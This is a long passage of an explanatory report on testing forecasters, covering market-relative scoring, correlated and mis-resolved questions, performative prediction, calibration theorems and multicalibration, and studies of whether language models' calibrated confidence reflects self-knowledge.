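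The simplest remedy is to score forecasters on how much they improve on the market price, so that a forecaster who copies it scores zero. *Foresight Arena* does this by subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. The drawback is that this method needs many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 settled forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02, and about four times as many for 0.01.

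A forecaster can do worse than the market and still know something the market doesn't. For a market price m and an AI forecast p, the Brier score of their average is

½(m − y)² + ½(p − y)² − ¼(p − m)²

Suppose the market scores 0.100, the AI scores 0.110, and the squared difference between their forecasts averages 0.04. The average of their forecasts then scores 0.095, which is better than either alone because lower scores are better. In the personal newsletter *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, Flahavan describes an AI system that scored worse than the market but, when combined with the market price, improved on the price alone.

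Some AI systems also seem to make money against market prices. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the startup FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and a developer behind Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These are selected winners, and profit also depends on timing and bet size. In a trial that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite, six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days, and all lost at least 16% on Kalshi.

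### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, using a backtest that started in November 2024 and included precautions against leakage. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, summarises the results. The AI did about as well as the market, which may be because it used market prices as an input. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on trackers based on those prices. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

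According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. A single success like this proves little, because even if the market's 92% were perfectly calibrated, someone who rounded it up to 100% would beat it 92% of the time and be badly wrong the other 8%.

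Fortune (2026) describes a study in which Kalshi had a perfect record on Fed decisions. The Fed makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the study covered only a dozen or so, and most of them surprised nobody. Much of Kalshi's advantage over other forecasters came from the September 2024 meeting, when the Fed cut rates by more than many expected. That was the only decision in the study that the other forecasters got wrong.

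### Many questions that depend on one event

Two hundred questions that all turn on the same election contain far less evidence than two hundred unrelated ones. Suppose any two of a forecaster's n scores have a correlation of ρ. The average score is then as uncertain as it would be with only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 200 questions, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number to 67, and one of 0.1 reduces it to fewer than 10. At 0.1, even a million questions count for no more than 10. Spreading the questions over separate events helps a lot. If 20 unrelated events have ten questions each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number is 200/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 105.

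When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can also get the best score by gambling on that event. In an example adapted from Paleka and colleagues, two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and 200 policies each have a two-thirds chance of adoption if the first candidate wins and a one-third chance if the second does. An honest forecaster gives each policy a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who bets on the first candidate gives each policy a 67% chance and scores about 0.22 if that candidate wins and 0.33 if the other does. The gambler's score is worse on average but beats the honest forecaster's about half the time. If a third forecaster bets on the second candidate, the honest forecaster has less than a 1% chance of finishing first.

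The correlation between two of the gambler's scores is 1/9, so the 200 questions are equivalent to fewer than nine independent ones. This correlation can distort a ranking even if nobody gambles deliberately. If many systems with different biases enter a contest, the one whose bias happened to match that year's events is likely to come first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single election affects them all. Zhang and Stadie resample questions in groups, by platform and month, to calculate their confidence intervals.

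Calibration measures can also fail to measure foresight. Suppose 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% will look perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 will win. A better informed forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the others 0.5%. If a favourite wins, 20% of the 10% forecasts come true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated. Paleka and colleagues use this example to argue that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. But one conclave can't test the 10% forecasts, because the share of favourites who win can only be 0% or 20%.

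### Which questions people ask, and which settle first

A good average may come mostly from one kind of question. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from a database of armed conflicts. All 3,220 used one of two templates, about whether a type of event in a country will exceed its recent average or exceed it about tenfold. Skill at such questions may not carry over to a peace negotiation. Prediction markets are skewed toward other topics. Polymarket, for example, has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency prices. Reporting results separately by topic and by time to settlement would let readers see where a system does well.

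Scoring questions as they settle introduces another bias, even in a live test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events happening by 2030, and is perfectly calibrated. After a year, perhaps eight of the events have happened and those questions have settled as yes, but none of the others can settle as no until the deadline. Every settled question is therefore a yes, which makes the 30% forecasts look far too low. A forecaster who overestimated every probability would look much better. The tester can avoid this bias by waiting until the deadline and scoring all the questions together.

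### Disputed and mistaken outcomes

Scoring a forecast requires someone to decide what happened, and the question's wording doesn't always make the answer clear. If a question asks whether one country will "invade" another, a forecaster could correctly foresee a brief cross-border raid and still score badly because whoever settles the question reads "invade" differently. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways. They also cite an automatic method, using a language model with web search, that had an error rate of 1% to 5%.

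Errors in recording outcomes penalise confident forecasters most. Suppose testers record the wrong outcome for 5% of questions, regardless of the answer. An event with a true probability of 99% will then be recorded as a yes only 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1% of the time, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 94.1%. A proper scoring rule still rewards forecasters for giving their honest probability of the recorded outcome, but this now differs from their probability of the event. Paleka and colleagues show that with this error rate, and true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, forecasters would improve their log score by never going below 9% or above 91%. Precise wording and rechecking surprising outcomes reduce the problem, although rechecking only the surprises misses errors that match expectations.

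### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring normally assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. This is reasonable for rain, but a published forecast that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the risks of its forecasting bot. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts, as when a warning of a shortage leads suppliers to increase production.

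Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem its name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Suppose that after a forecaster publishes the probability p, the bank fails with probability

g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The only calibrated forecast is 50%, because only there does the published forecast p equal g(p), the chance that the bank fails once p is published. Its expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead publishes 0%, the bank fails 10% of the time and the expected score improves to 0.10. Publishing 100% raises the chance of failure to 90% and also scores 0.10. The Brier score is no longer proper, because the forecaster scores better by making the outcome more predictable than by publishing the calibrated forecast. A forecaster who cared only about the score would also have no reason to prefer 0% to 100%, even though publishing 0% would probably save the bank and publishing 100%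 would probably destroy it.

When a published forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be calibrated. If a bank's customers ignore a low forecast of its failure but panic at a high one, the bank might have a 5% chance of failing after a 5% forecast and a 90% chance after a 90% forecast. A perfect calibration record can't show which forecast would have been better for the customers.

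Few people act on forecasts made only for a benchmark, so the influence of forecasts on events probably has little effect on current scores. It will matter more if banks and governments start relying on the same few AI systems. Benchmarks can prevent the problem by keeping forecasts sealed until the outcome is known. *Foresight Arena* seals them only until the entry deadline, which stops entrants from copying each other but leaves time for the published forecasts to influence events.

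## Whether calibration proves that a forecaster knows anything

Calibration doesn't prove that a forecaster understands the subject. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated about rain, whatever the weather turns out to be. Calibration is still valuable, because someone who acts on calibrated probabilities as if they were true gets, on average, the results those probabilities imply.

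### What a calibrated forecast is worth

Suppose a fruit grower can protect a crop from frost for $200 a night, and a frost on an unprotected night costs $1,000. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 20%. Over 100 nights, a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of frost on 60 nights and a 40% chance on the other 40.

The grower protects the crop only on the 40 riskier nights, which costs $8,000. The forecasts imply six frosts on the other 60 nights, for a loss of $6,000. Because the forecasts are calibrated, six frosts occur on those nights, and the total is $14,000, as the forecasts implied.

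A second forecaster says 22% every night, which is the overall frost rate and so is also calibrated. The grower now protects the crop every night and pays $20,000, again exactly what the forecasts imply. Knowing which 22 nights would have frost could have kept the cost to $4,400. Calibrated forecasts let the grower predict the expected cost accurately, but only better discrimination between nights with and without frost can lower it.

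The grower doesn't need full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that forecasts only have to be right on average over all the cases that lead to the same action. The average forecast must match the frost rate on the nights when the grower protects the crop, and also on the nights when the grower doesn't. If the grower knows only this about the forecasts, treating them as true gives the best result that can be guaranteed.

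### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

The proof starts from the forecast p being the forecaster's expected value for the outcome y (1 or 0), given everything known so far. The forecaster therefore expects the error y − p to average zero, whatever happened earlier. Since earlier errors don't help to predict later ones, the forecaster expects the errors to cancel out over a long series. The same holds for any set of days chosen before their outcomes are known, such as all Mondays, all days after rain or all days with a 30% forecast.

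Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on the paper, gives the example of someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person's beliefs are coherent, meaning consistent with one another, so by Dawid's theorem the person must expect to be calibrated. That expectation follows from coherence alone, so it isn't evidence that the person knows anything about the weather.

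The theorem also means that a coherent forecaster can't learn from a bad record. Suppose the temperature has been above the forecaster's median estimate on 80% of many days. The forecaster already used that record to make the next forecast, so correcting the forecast for it would mean giving two probabilities for the same event on the same information. Dawid thought a sensible person should make the correction anyway, and came to doubt that coherence is always the right standard. He saw no such problem for a statistical system, because its users never considered it infallible and can modify or discard it when its predictions fail. The same reasoning applies to recalibrating an AI system.

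### Sequences that defeat a predictable forecaster

Dawid wondered whether some coherent method might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in one page that none can be. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast x as follows:

- If x is 50% or less, it rains with probability x + 50%.
- If x is above 50%, it rains with probability 100% − x.

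In one example, it rains 70% of the time after a 20% forecast and 30% of the time after a 70% forecast, and no forecast matches the resulting frequency. Dawid gave a simpler example, in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

These examples don't require weather that reacts to forecasts if the forecaster uses a deterministic method, which always gives the same forecast after the same history. An opponent who has the method can calculate its forecasts in advance and write down the whole sequence of wet and dry days before the first day. No deterministic method can therefore guarantee calibration on every sequence, though one may do very well in practice because real weather isn't chosen by an opponent.

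### How an ignorant forecaster can become calibrated

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses some forecasts at random can guarantee calibration. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), the paper took seven years to get published, partly because several journals rejected it on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

Hart sets out a short proof that he first gave in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", an imaginary opponent who chooses the weather. Each day, the rainmaker chooses rain or no rain while the forecaster chooses one of N evenly spaced probabilities. After T days, the score is the expected calibration error (ECE), with a separate group for each probability. The forecaster wants a low score. The proof has five steps:

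1. Suppose for now that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. If the rainmaker throws dice, the forecaster knows the odds but not how the dice will fall. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest allowed probability.
2. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error. With ten allowed forecasts, from 5% to 95%, this is 5 percentage points.
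3. Chance adds little in a long game. Over n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from its expected value by at most ½√n on average. Adding this up over N forecasts and dividing by T gives at most ½√(N/T), which is also 1/(2N) when T = N³.
4. The forecaster can therefore keep the expected error to 1/N against any strategy known in advance.
5. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to games with finitely many strategies in which both players may randomise. If the forecaster can keep the error to 1/N against each known strategy, then a single randomised strategy keeps it to 1/N against all of them. The forecaster no longer needs to know anything about the rainmaker.

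The last step would fail without randomness. In a game where one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the other, that player can always win if they know the other's choice, but neither heads nor tails guarantees a win if they don't.

This proof guarantees an average error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 days and 0.05 after 8,000. Guaranteeing 0.01 takes a million days, which is over 2,700 years of daily forecasts.

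The guarantee depends on the order of moves. The rainmaker may remember all past weather and forecasts, and may even know the forecaster's method, but must choose today's weather without seeing the forecaster's random choice for today. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual opponent in the same way, as seeing everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. If the rainmaker could see the forecast first, Dawid's rule would defeat any forecaster. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover published forecasts of a bank's failure if the bank's customers react to them.

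Hart's proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Other researchers have found explicit methods, and Hart considers the one in Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) the simplest. Its basic idea is to choose at random between two neighbouring forecasts whose past errors have opposite signs.

Suppose a forecaster has said 40% on 50 days, of which 24 were rainy, four more than forecast, and 50% on another 50 days, of which 21 were rainy, four fewer than forecast. The total error is eight days. Today the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, a 40% forecast adds 0.6 days to the total error and a 50% forecast subtracts 0.5. If it stays dry, a 40% forecast subtracts 0.4 and a 50% forecast adds 0.5. The expected increase is 0.05 days in both cases, so even someone who controlled the weather and wanted to spoil the forecaster's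 record couldn't do much damage if they had to choose before the toss. The forecaster used only the past record and a coin, and knew nothing about clouds or air pressure.

This method needs feedback after every forecast, so a language model that answers 200 questions without learning any results in between can't use it. If the model is calibrated, it must already have had some information about how often such answers are right, even if only an overall rate. A system whose developers recalibrate it after each round of settled questions is closer to the ignorant forecaster.

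Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) shows that someone who sees another forecaster's predictions can use bookkeeping of this kind to beat that forecaster's Brier score, in the long run, by its full reliability term. For forecaster C, who exaggerated the difference between the wet and dry seasons, this would improve the score about as much as recalibration does. The remaining advantage over a constant forecast comes from C's knowledge of the seasons, which the bookkeeping can't replace.

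### Can a stricter test detect ignorance?

An obvious response is to check calibration separately on different kinds of days. *Calibration*, a survey of this research by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives the example of weather that alternates between dry and wet days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, but checking odd and even days separately shows that the forecasts miss the pattern.

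Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days followed by two dry days. Half of the odd days and half of the even days are wet, so a forecaster who always says 50% passes a calibration check on each group. A check on days that follow two dry days would catch the mistake, because those days are always wet. But adding checks doesn't solve the problem in general. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

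In the same year, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration. His theorem covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities is very likely to pass. For every such test, some randomised forecasting method is just as likely to pass on any sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of what produces them.

The reasoning resembles Hart's. A forecaster who knew how the outcomes would arise could pass the test by announcing the true probabilities. The minimax argument then gives one strategy that passes whatever process generates the outcomes. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test of the same kind.

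If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain in a one-day test and it rains, the tester can't reject the forecast without also rejecting a perfectly informed forecaster 30% of the time. A longer record reduces this problem, but for any fixed length, a forecaster who knows nothing can still pass by using a randomised strategy.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni then found a way around the theorem with a test that an ignorant forecaster can't pass, though it may take extremely long to fail one. The test also uses the forecasts that the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently. They showed that no test gets around the theorem if it uses only actual forecasts and outcomes and any failure must come within a finite time. Eran Shmaya later proved that this holds even without the time limit.

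Another way to stop a forecaster from passing a test without knowing anything is to limit its computing power. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra describe a test for outcomes that spell out a large number in binary, followed by its factors. A forecaster fails unless it gives the correct factors a high probability. To pass without knowing how the outcomes were generated, it would have to factor large numbers, which mathematicians believe no ordinary computer can do quickly. In their survey, Foster and Vohra therefore recommend being suspicious when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

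A tester can also assume something about the source of the outcomes, for example that a forecaster can learn its main patterns in a reasonable time. Some tests can then distinguish informed forecasters from ignorant ones, but the conclusion depends on the assumption as well as on the forecaster's record.

These theorems are weaker evidence against any particular forecaster than they may seem. They prove that some strategy could pass a test without knowledge, but that strategy may be complicated and depend on the test. When a system that wasn't built for the test passes it, knowledge may be a much more likely explanation.

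### Comparing forecasters with each other

Testing forecasters against each other makes ignorance harder to hide. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster remains calibrated when the cases are sorted by another forecaster's predictions. Suppose two forecasters are both calibrated, but one always says 50%, while the other says 10% on half the days and 90% on the rest. On the days when the second says 90%, the event happens 90% of the time, so the first forecaster's 50% is too low and it fails the test. The second passes because sorting by the first's constant forecast leaves all the cases in one group.

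Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a test of two forecasters that can be understood as a running comparison of their probabilities. Each day, the tester takes the probability the first forecaster gave to what happened, divides it by the probability the second gave, and multiplies the running product by this ratio. If the second forecaster knows the true probabilities, the product has an expected value of 1 at all times, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. An ignorant first forecaster can avoid falling behind only by giving nearly the same forecasts as the second.

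On the scale of Metaculus's head-to-head score, a product of 20 is a total lead of about 300 points.

Such comparisons can fail if one forecaster knows the other's method, because the other's forecasts and the scoring rule then amount to a known test, and the earlier theorems apply again. Sealing the forecasts until the deadline helps prevent this. Comparison also can't prove that the winner knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can still all pass a comparative test with false forecasts.

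### Opposite errors in two groups

Calibration over a whole population can hide errors that cancel out between groups. Suppose a medical system gives each of 800 patients either a 20% or a 60% risk of some illness.

| Forecast | Group 1 patients who became ill | Group 2 patients who became ill | All patients who became ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
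| 60% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall and separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones fairly well. But every forecast for group 1 is 10 percentage points too high, and every forecast for group 2 is 10 points too low.

This matters to a doctor who sees only group 2. Suppose a treatment costs $250 and always prevents an illness that costs $1,000. Treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 25%, so the doctor doesn't treat the 200 patients with 20% forecasts and expects a loss of $40,000. The actual loss is $60,000, while treating them all would have cost $50,000. The payoff guarantee held for the whole population but not for this doctor's patients.

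*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, introduced multicalibration to prevent such errors. It requires approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection, so that for each group S and each forecast p,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in S) ≈ p

The groups may overlap, so one patient can count as a woman, a smoker and a person over 60. Developers can reach multicalibration by repeatedly finding a group whose outcomes differ greatly from a given forecast and correcting that forecast for the group. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the square of the error times the share of cases affected. If every correction is at least 10 percentage points and affects at least 5% of cases, each one lowers the score by at least 0.0005. A system that starts by forecasting 50% for every case has a score of 0.25, so it needs at most 500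 corrections.

A multicalibrated predictor provably exists for any collection of large groups, and it needs to be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The groups must be large because a tester can't estimate the frequency of an illness from two or three patients.

Multicalibration, which requires calibration within specified groups, is stronger evidence of knowledge than ordinary calibration, because a system that gives everyone the base rate fails the test when risks differ between groups. But the test covers only the groups that someone thought to include, and a system can pass it by using past frequencies, without any grasp of what causes the outcomes it predicts.

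### Outcome indistinguishability

Perhaps a tester should ask only whether the available evidence could refute a forecaster's probabilities. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses an idea from cryptography to turn this question into a definition.

In the simplest version, which *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) also describes, a computer program called a distinguisher receives a case together with an outcome. The outcome is either the real one or a simulated one, drawn at random with the probability that the system predicted. The distinguisher then accepts or rejects the pair. The system's predictions are outcome indistinguishable if, for every distinguisher d in a chosen set,

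|P(d accepts real pairs) − P(d accepts simulated pairs)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small permitted difference.

For the medical system, a distinguisher could accept a pair whenever the patient is in group 2 and the outcome is illness. It would accept 200 of the 800 real pairs, or 25%. The forecasts imply only 40 + 120 = 160 such cases, so it would accept 20% of the simulated pairs. The 5-point difference shows that the simulated outcomes don't come from the same source as the real ones.

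Stricter versions of the requirement give the distinguisher access to the forecast or to the system itself. The version with access to the forecast is closely related to multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues show how to build predictors that meet every version, but find that the stricter ones can require much more computation.

A system meets the definition if no distinguisher in the set can distinguish its simulated outcomes from real ones. This doesn't imply that the system has found each patient's true risk, which nobody can observe. How much passing shows depends on the distinguishers, since a set that doesn't use group membership would never detect the errors in the table.

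### Is calibration the equivalent of truth?

A belief that it will rain is correct if it rains, but it is less obvious what would make a 60% degree of belief correct. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, suggests that calibration is to degrees of belief what truth is to ordinary beliefs. He uses this idea to justify the requirement that degrees of belief follow the laws of probability.

Suppose someone in Toronto says that the chance of rain or snow today is 1/5, based on an almanac, but that the chance of snow is 1/3, because it is a cold, overcast December day. In any set of days, those with snow can't outnumber those with rain or snow, so the two forecasts can't both match the observed frequencies. At least one must be off by at least 6.7 percentage points.

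Van Fraassen proves that degrees of belief can come arbitrarily close to calibration in some possible world if and only if they obey the laws of probability. He argues that it would be unreasonable to hold beliefs that could never be vindicated. This justifies obeying those laws, but it doesn't show that a person who obeys them knows anything. Kadane's believer in rain on odd-numbered days, for example, would also be calibrated in some possible world.

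Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since by Dawid's theorem every coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run. He also argued that scoring people on short-run calibration encourages them to ignore relevant evidence and report the frequency of a larger class of events, because that frequency is easier to predict.

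In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), Joyce builds on Seidenfeld's work with an example of four propositions, the first two of which are true. The table gives three people's degrees of belief in them, with Brier scores added. Calibration error here means the reliability term of the Brier score.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposition (true) | 50% | 100% | 90% |
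| Second proposition (true) | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Third proposition (false) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Fourth proposition (false) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |

Person 2 is closer to the truth on every proposition, but person 1 has the better calibration. Suppose person 3 has strong evidence for the first two propositions and learns that exactly two of the four are true. Person 3 should then lower the last two probabilities toward zero, but could guarantee perfect calibration by ignoring the evidence and lowering the first two to 50%.

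Joyce concludes that calibration isn't a reasonable measure of accuracy. He requires instead that a score always improve when a degree of belief moves closer to the truth, and the Brier score meets this condition. The example rules out calibration as the only standard, but it is less damaging to van Fraassen's broader view, which also recognises informativeness as a separate aim. Joyce also objects that van Fraassen's proof relies on being able to add as many similar imaginary cases as necessary, and he sees no reason why rational belief should depend on that.

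The dispute arises from the problem of choosing a reference class, the set of cases to compare with the one at hand. A patient in group 2 with a 20% forecast belongs to a class in which 20% become ill and to a smaller one in which 30% do. Narrowing the class by age and medical history would give other figures. If it were narrowed until it contained only this patient, the frequency would be either 0% or 100%.

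Van Fraassen thinks rationality limits the choice of reference class but doesn't determine it. Dawid doubts that forecasters would agree on which days count as alike, so he avoids talking about a day's "true" probability of rain. An ordinary calibration test doesn't require the tester to choose a class, because it groups together all cases that received the same forecast. The forecaster therefore decides which cases count as alike, and can hide large differences between them by giving them the same probability.

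## Whether calibrated confidence is self-knowledge

A language model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence and half the time when it claims 50%. Such a record could mean that the model knows what it knows, or only that it has learned which questions are generally hard. The title of Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 study, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", suggests the first reading.

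### Two explanations for one record

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which models of a certain kind answer correctly 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they answer correctly 50% of the time. One such model can distinguish the hard questions from the easy ones, so it gives 90% confidence on each easy question and 50% on each hard one. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.17.

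A second model can also distinguish hard questions whose answers it has probably learned from those it probably hasn't. It assigns 90% confidence to its answers on half of the hard questions and 10% on the others, and its answers are correct at those rates. This model is perfectly calibrated too, but its Brier score is 0.09. Someone who had seen only other models' results could have supplied the first model's confidence levels, but not the second's.

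A researcher can test whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer lacks, by comparing its predictions with an outsider's. The model and the outsider, usually another language model, both estimate which questions the model will get right. If the outsider does equally well, the model's estimates are no evidence of privileged access. If the model does better, it may have privileged access or may just be better at predicting in general. A fair comparison therefore uses models of similar ability and gives both the same training.

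### A weaker model can flag a stronger model's mistakes

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar ran an early version of this comparison in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023). They collected answers from GPT-4 and two other chat models on twelve sets of questions, then used Meta's Llama 2 to estimate the confidence in each answer. The estimate was the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer to the same question, calculated without giving Llama 2 the chat model's answer.

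They ranked the answers by confidence and measured accuracy on the most confident 1%, the most confident 2% and so on up to all of them. The table gives the average of these accuracies. If the confidence were random, this average would equal the model's accuracy on all the answers.

| Model answering | Ordinary accuracy | Ranked by its own stated confidence | Ranked by Llama 2's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
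| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | 65.5% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 59.0% | 72.1% |

Even the confidence of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which got only 47.2% of the questions right, did about as well as, or better than, the stronger models' own stated confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

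The result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because stated confidence is a crude measure. GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, so its stated confidence couldn't rank those answers against each other. Adding Llama 2's probabilities with a weight of only 0.001 improved the ranking, mostly by breaking such ties. Llama 2's token probabilities also ranked its own answers much better than its stated confidence did. GPT-4 may have had similar information that its stated confidence didn't convey, but OpenAI didn't release its token probabilities at the time.

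### Training an outsider to predict correct answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made the comparison fairer by training both predictors. They trained Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on thousands of MMLU exam questions, each labeled with whether a given model had answered it correctly. Each of the two then predicted its own results and the other's on new questions.

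When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. But Llama answered about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same. Two predictors that had learned only the base rate would also have tied, so these two accuracies are poor evidence about self-knowledge.

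When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly. If Llama answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a predictor that would answer Canberra can identify the mistake without any information about Llama.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a general predictor on the combined records of eight models. Its input was the question, the answer and the name of the model that gave the answer. The table compares the general predictor with P(True), the probability each model assigned to its own answer being correct. The predictor's training data included no records from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B.

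| Model that answered | AUROC, own P(True) | AUROC, general predictor | ECE, own P(True) | ECE, general predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

The general predictor had been trained for the task, unlike the models judging themselves, so much of the difference may come from training. Qwen3-32B came close to the general predictor without that training.

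A comparison within a single model avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.835 on its own answers when trained only on its own record, and 0.867 when trained on eight records as the general predictor. Other models' mistakes would help if the skill is recognising hard questions and doubtful answers, but it is hard to see why they would help so much if the skill consisted of reading the model's own internal state.

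Other results fit this explanation. In a version where the predictor was given only the chosen letter, removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. In ten MMLU subjects, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than 5 percentage points, so a predictor could estimate any one model's accuracy fairly well from the subject's difficulty alone.

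But difficulty is only part of the explanation. Predictions improved when the predictor had the chosen letter as well as the question, and improved again when it had the full response. A model that writes "I believe the answer is 4" may be less reliable than one that writes "4". *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for written reasoning. Its method sorts answers by properties of the reasoning and corrects the estimated chance of being right within each group. This also improved calibration within topics on all four datasets tested, although the correction used no topic information. These signs of error come from the answering model and vary between answers, but anyone who reads the response can see them.

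### Why models predict their own behaviour better

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. They asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts, for example whether the second character of their answer would be an "i", or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

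Before training on this task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. After GPT-4o trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy in predicting itself on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. GPT-4o also trained on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, with as many examples as Llama itself had received. Llama still predicted its own behaviour more accurately, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. Llama's predictions were also better calibrated.

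*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that such an advantage may come from other differences between the two models, such as their training data. A further experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this concern. They took a model that could predict its own behaviour and trained it to behave differently, without giving it any new facts about its behaviour. Its predictions shifted toward the new behaviour. Differences between models can't explain this shift, because the experiment used only one model.

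The conflict with Xiao and colleagues' results probably arises because the models had to predict different things. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can predict the second character of its answer by working out the answer internally and reading off the character, which they call self-simulation. This doesn't work for predicting whether the answer is correct. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can simulate its answer perfectly and still not discover that it is wrong. Correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, so a better informed outsider has the advantage in predicting it.

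The choice of questions also matters. Binder and colleagues chose pairs of models that behaved differently on their tasks, so knowing how models generally behave was of limited use. But models tend to fail on the same exam questions, so private information can add less there.

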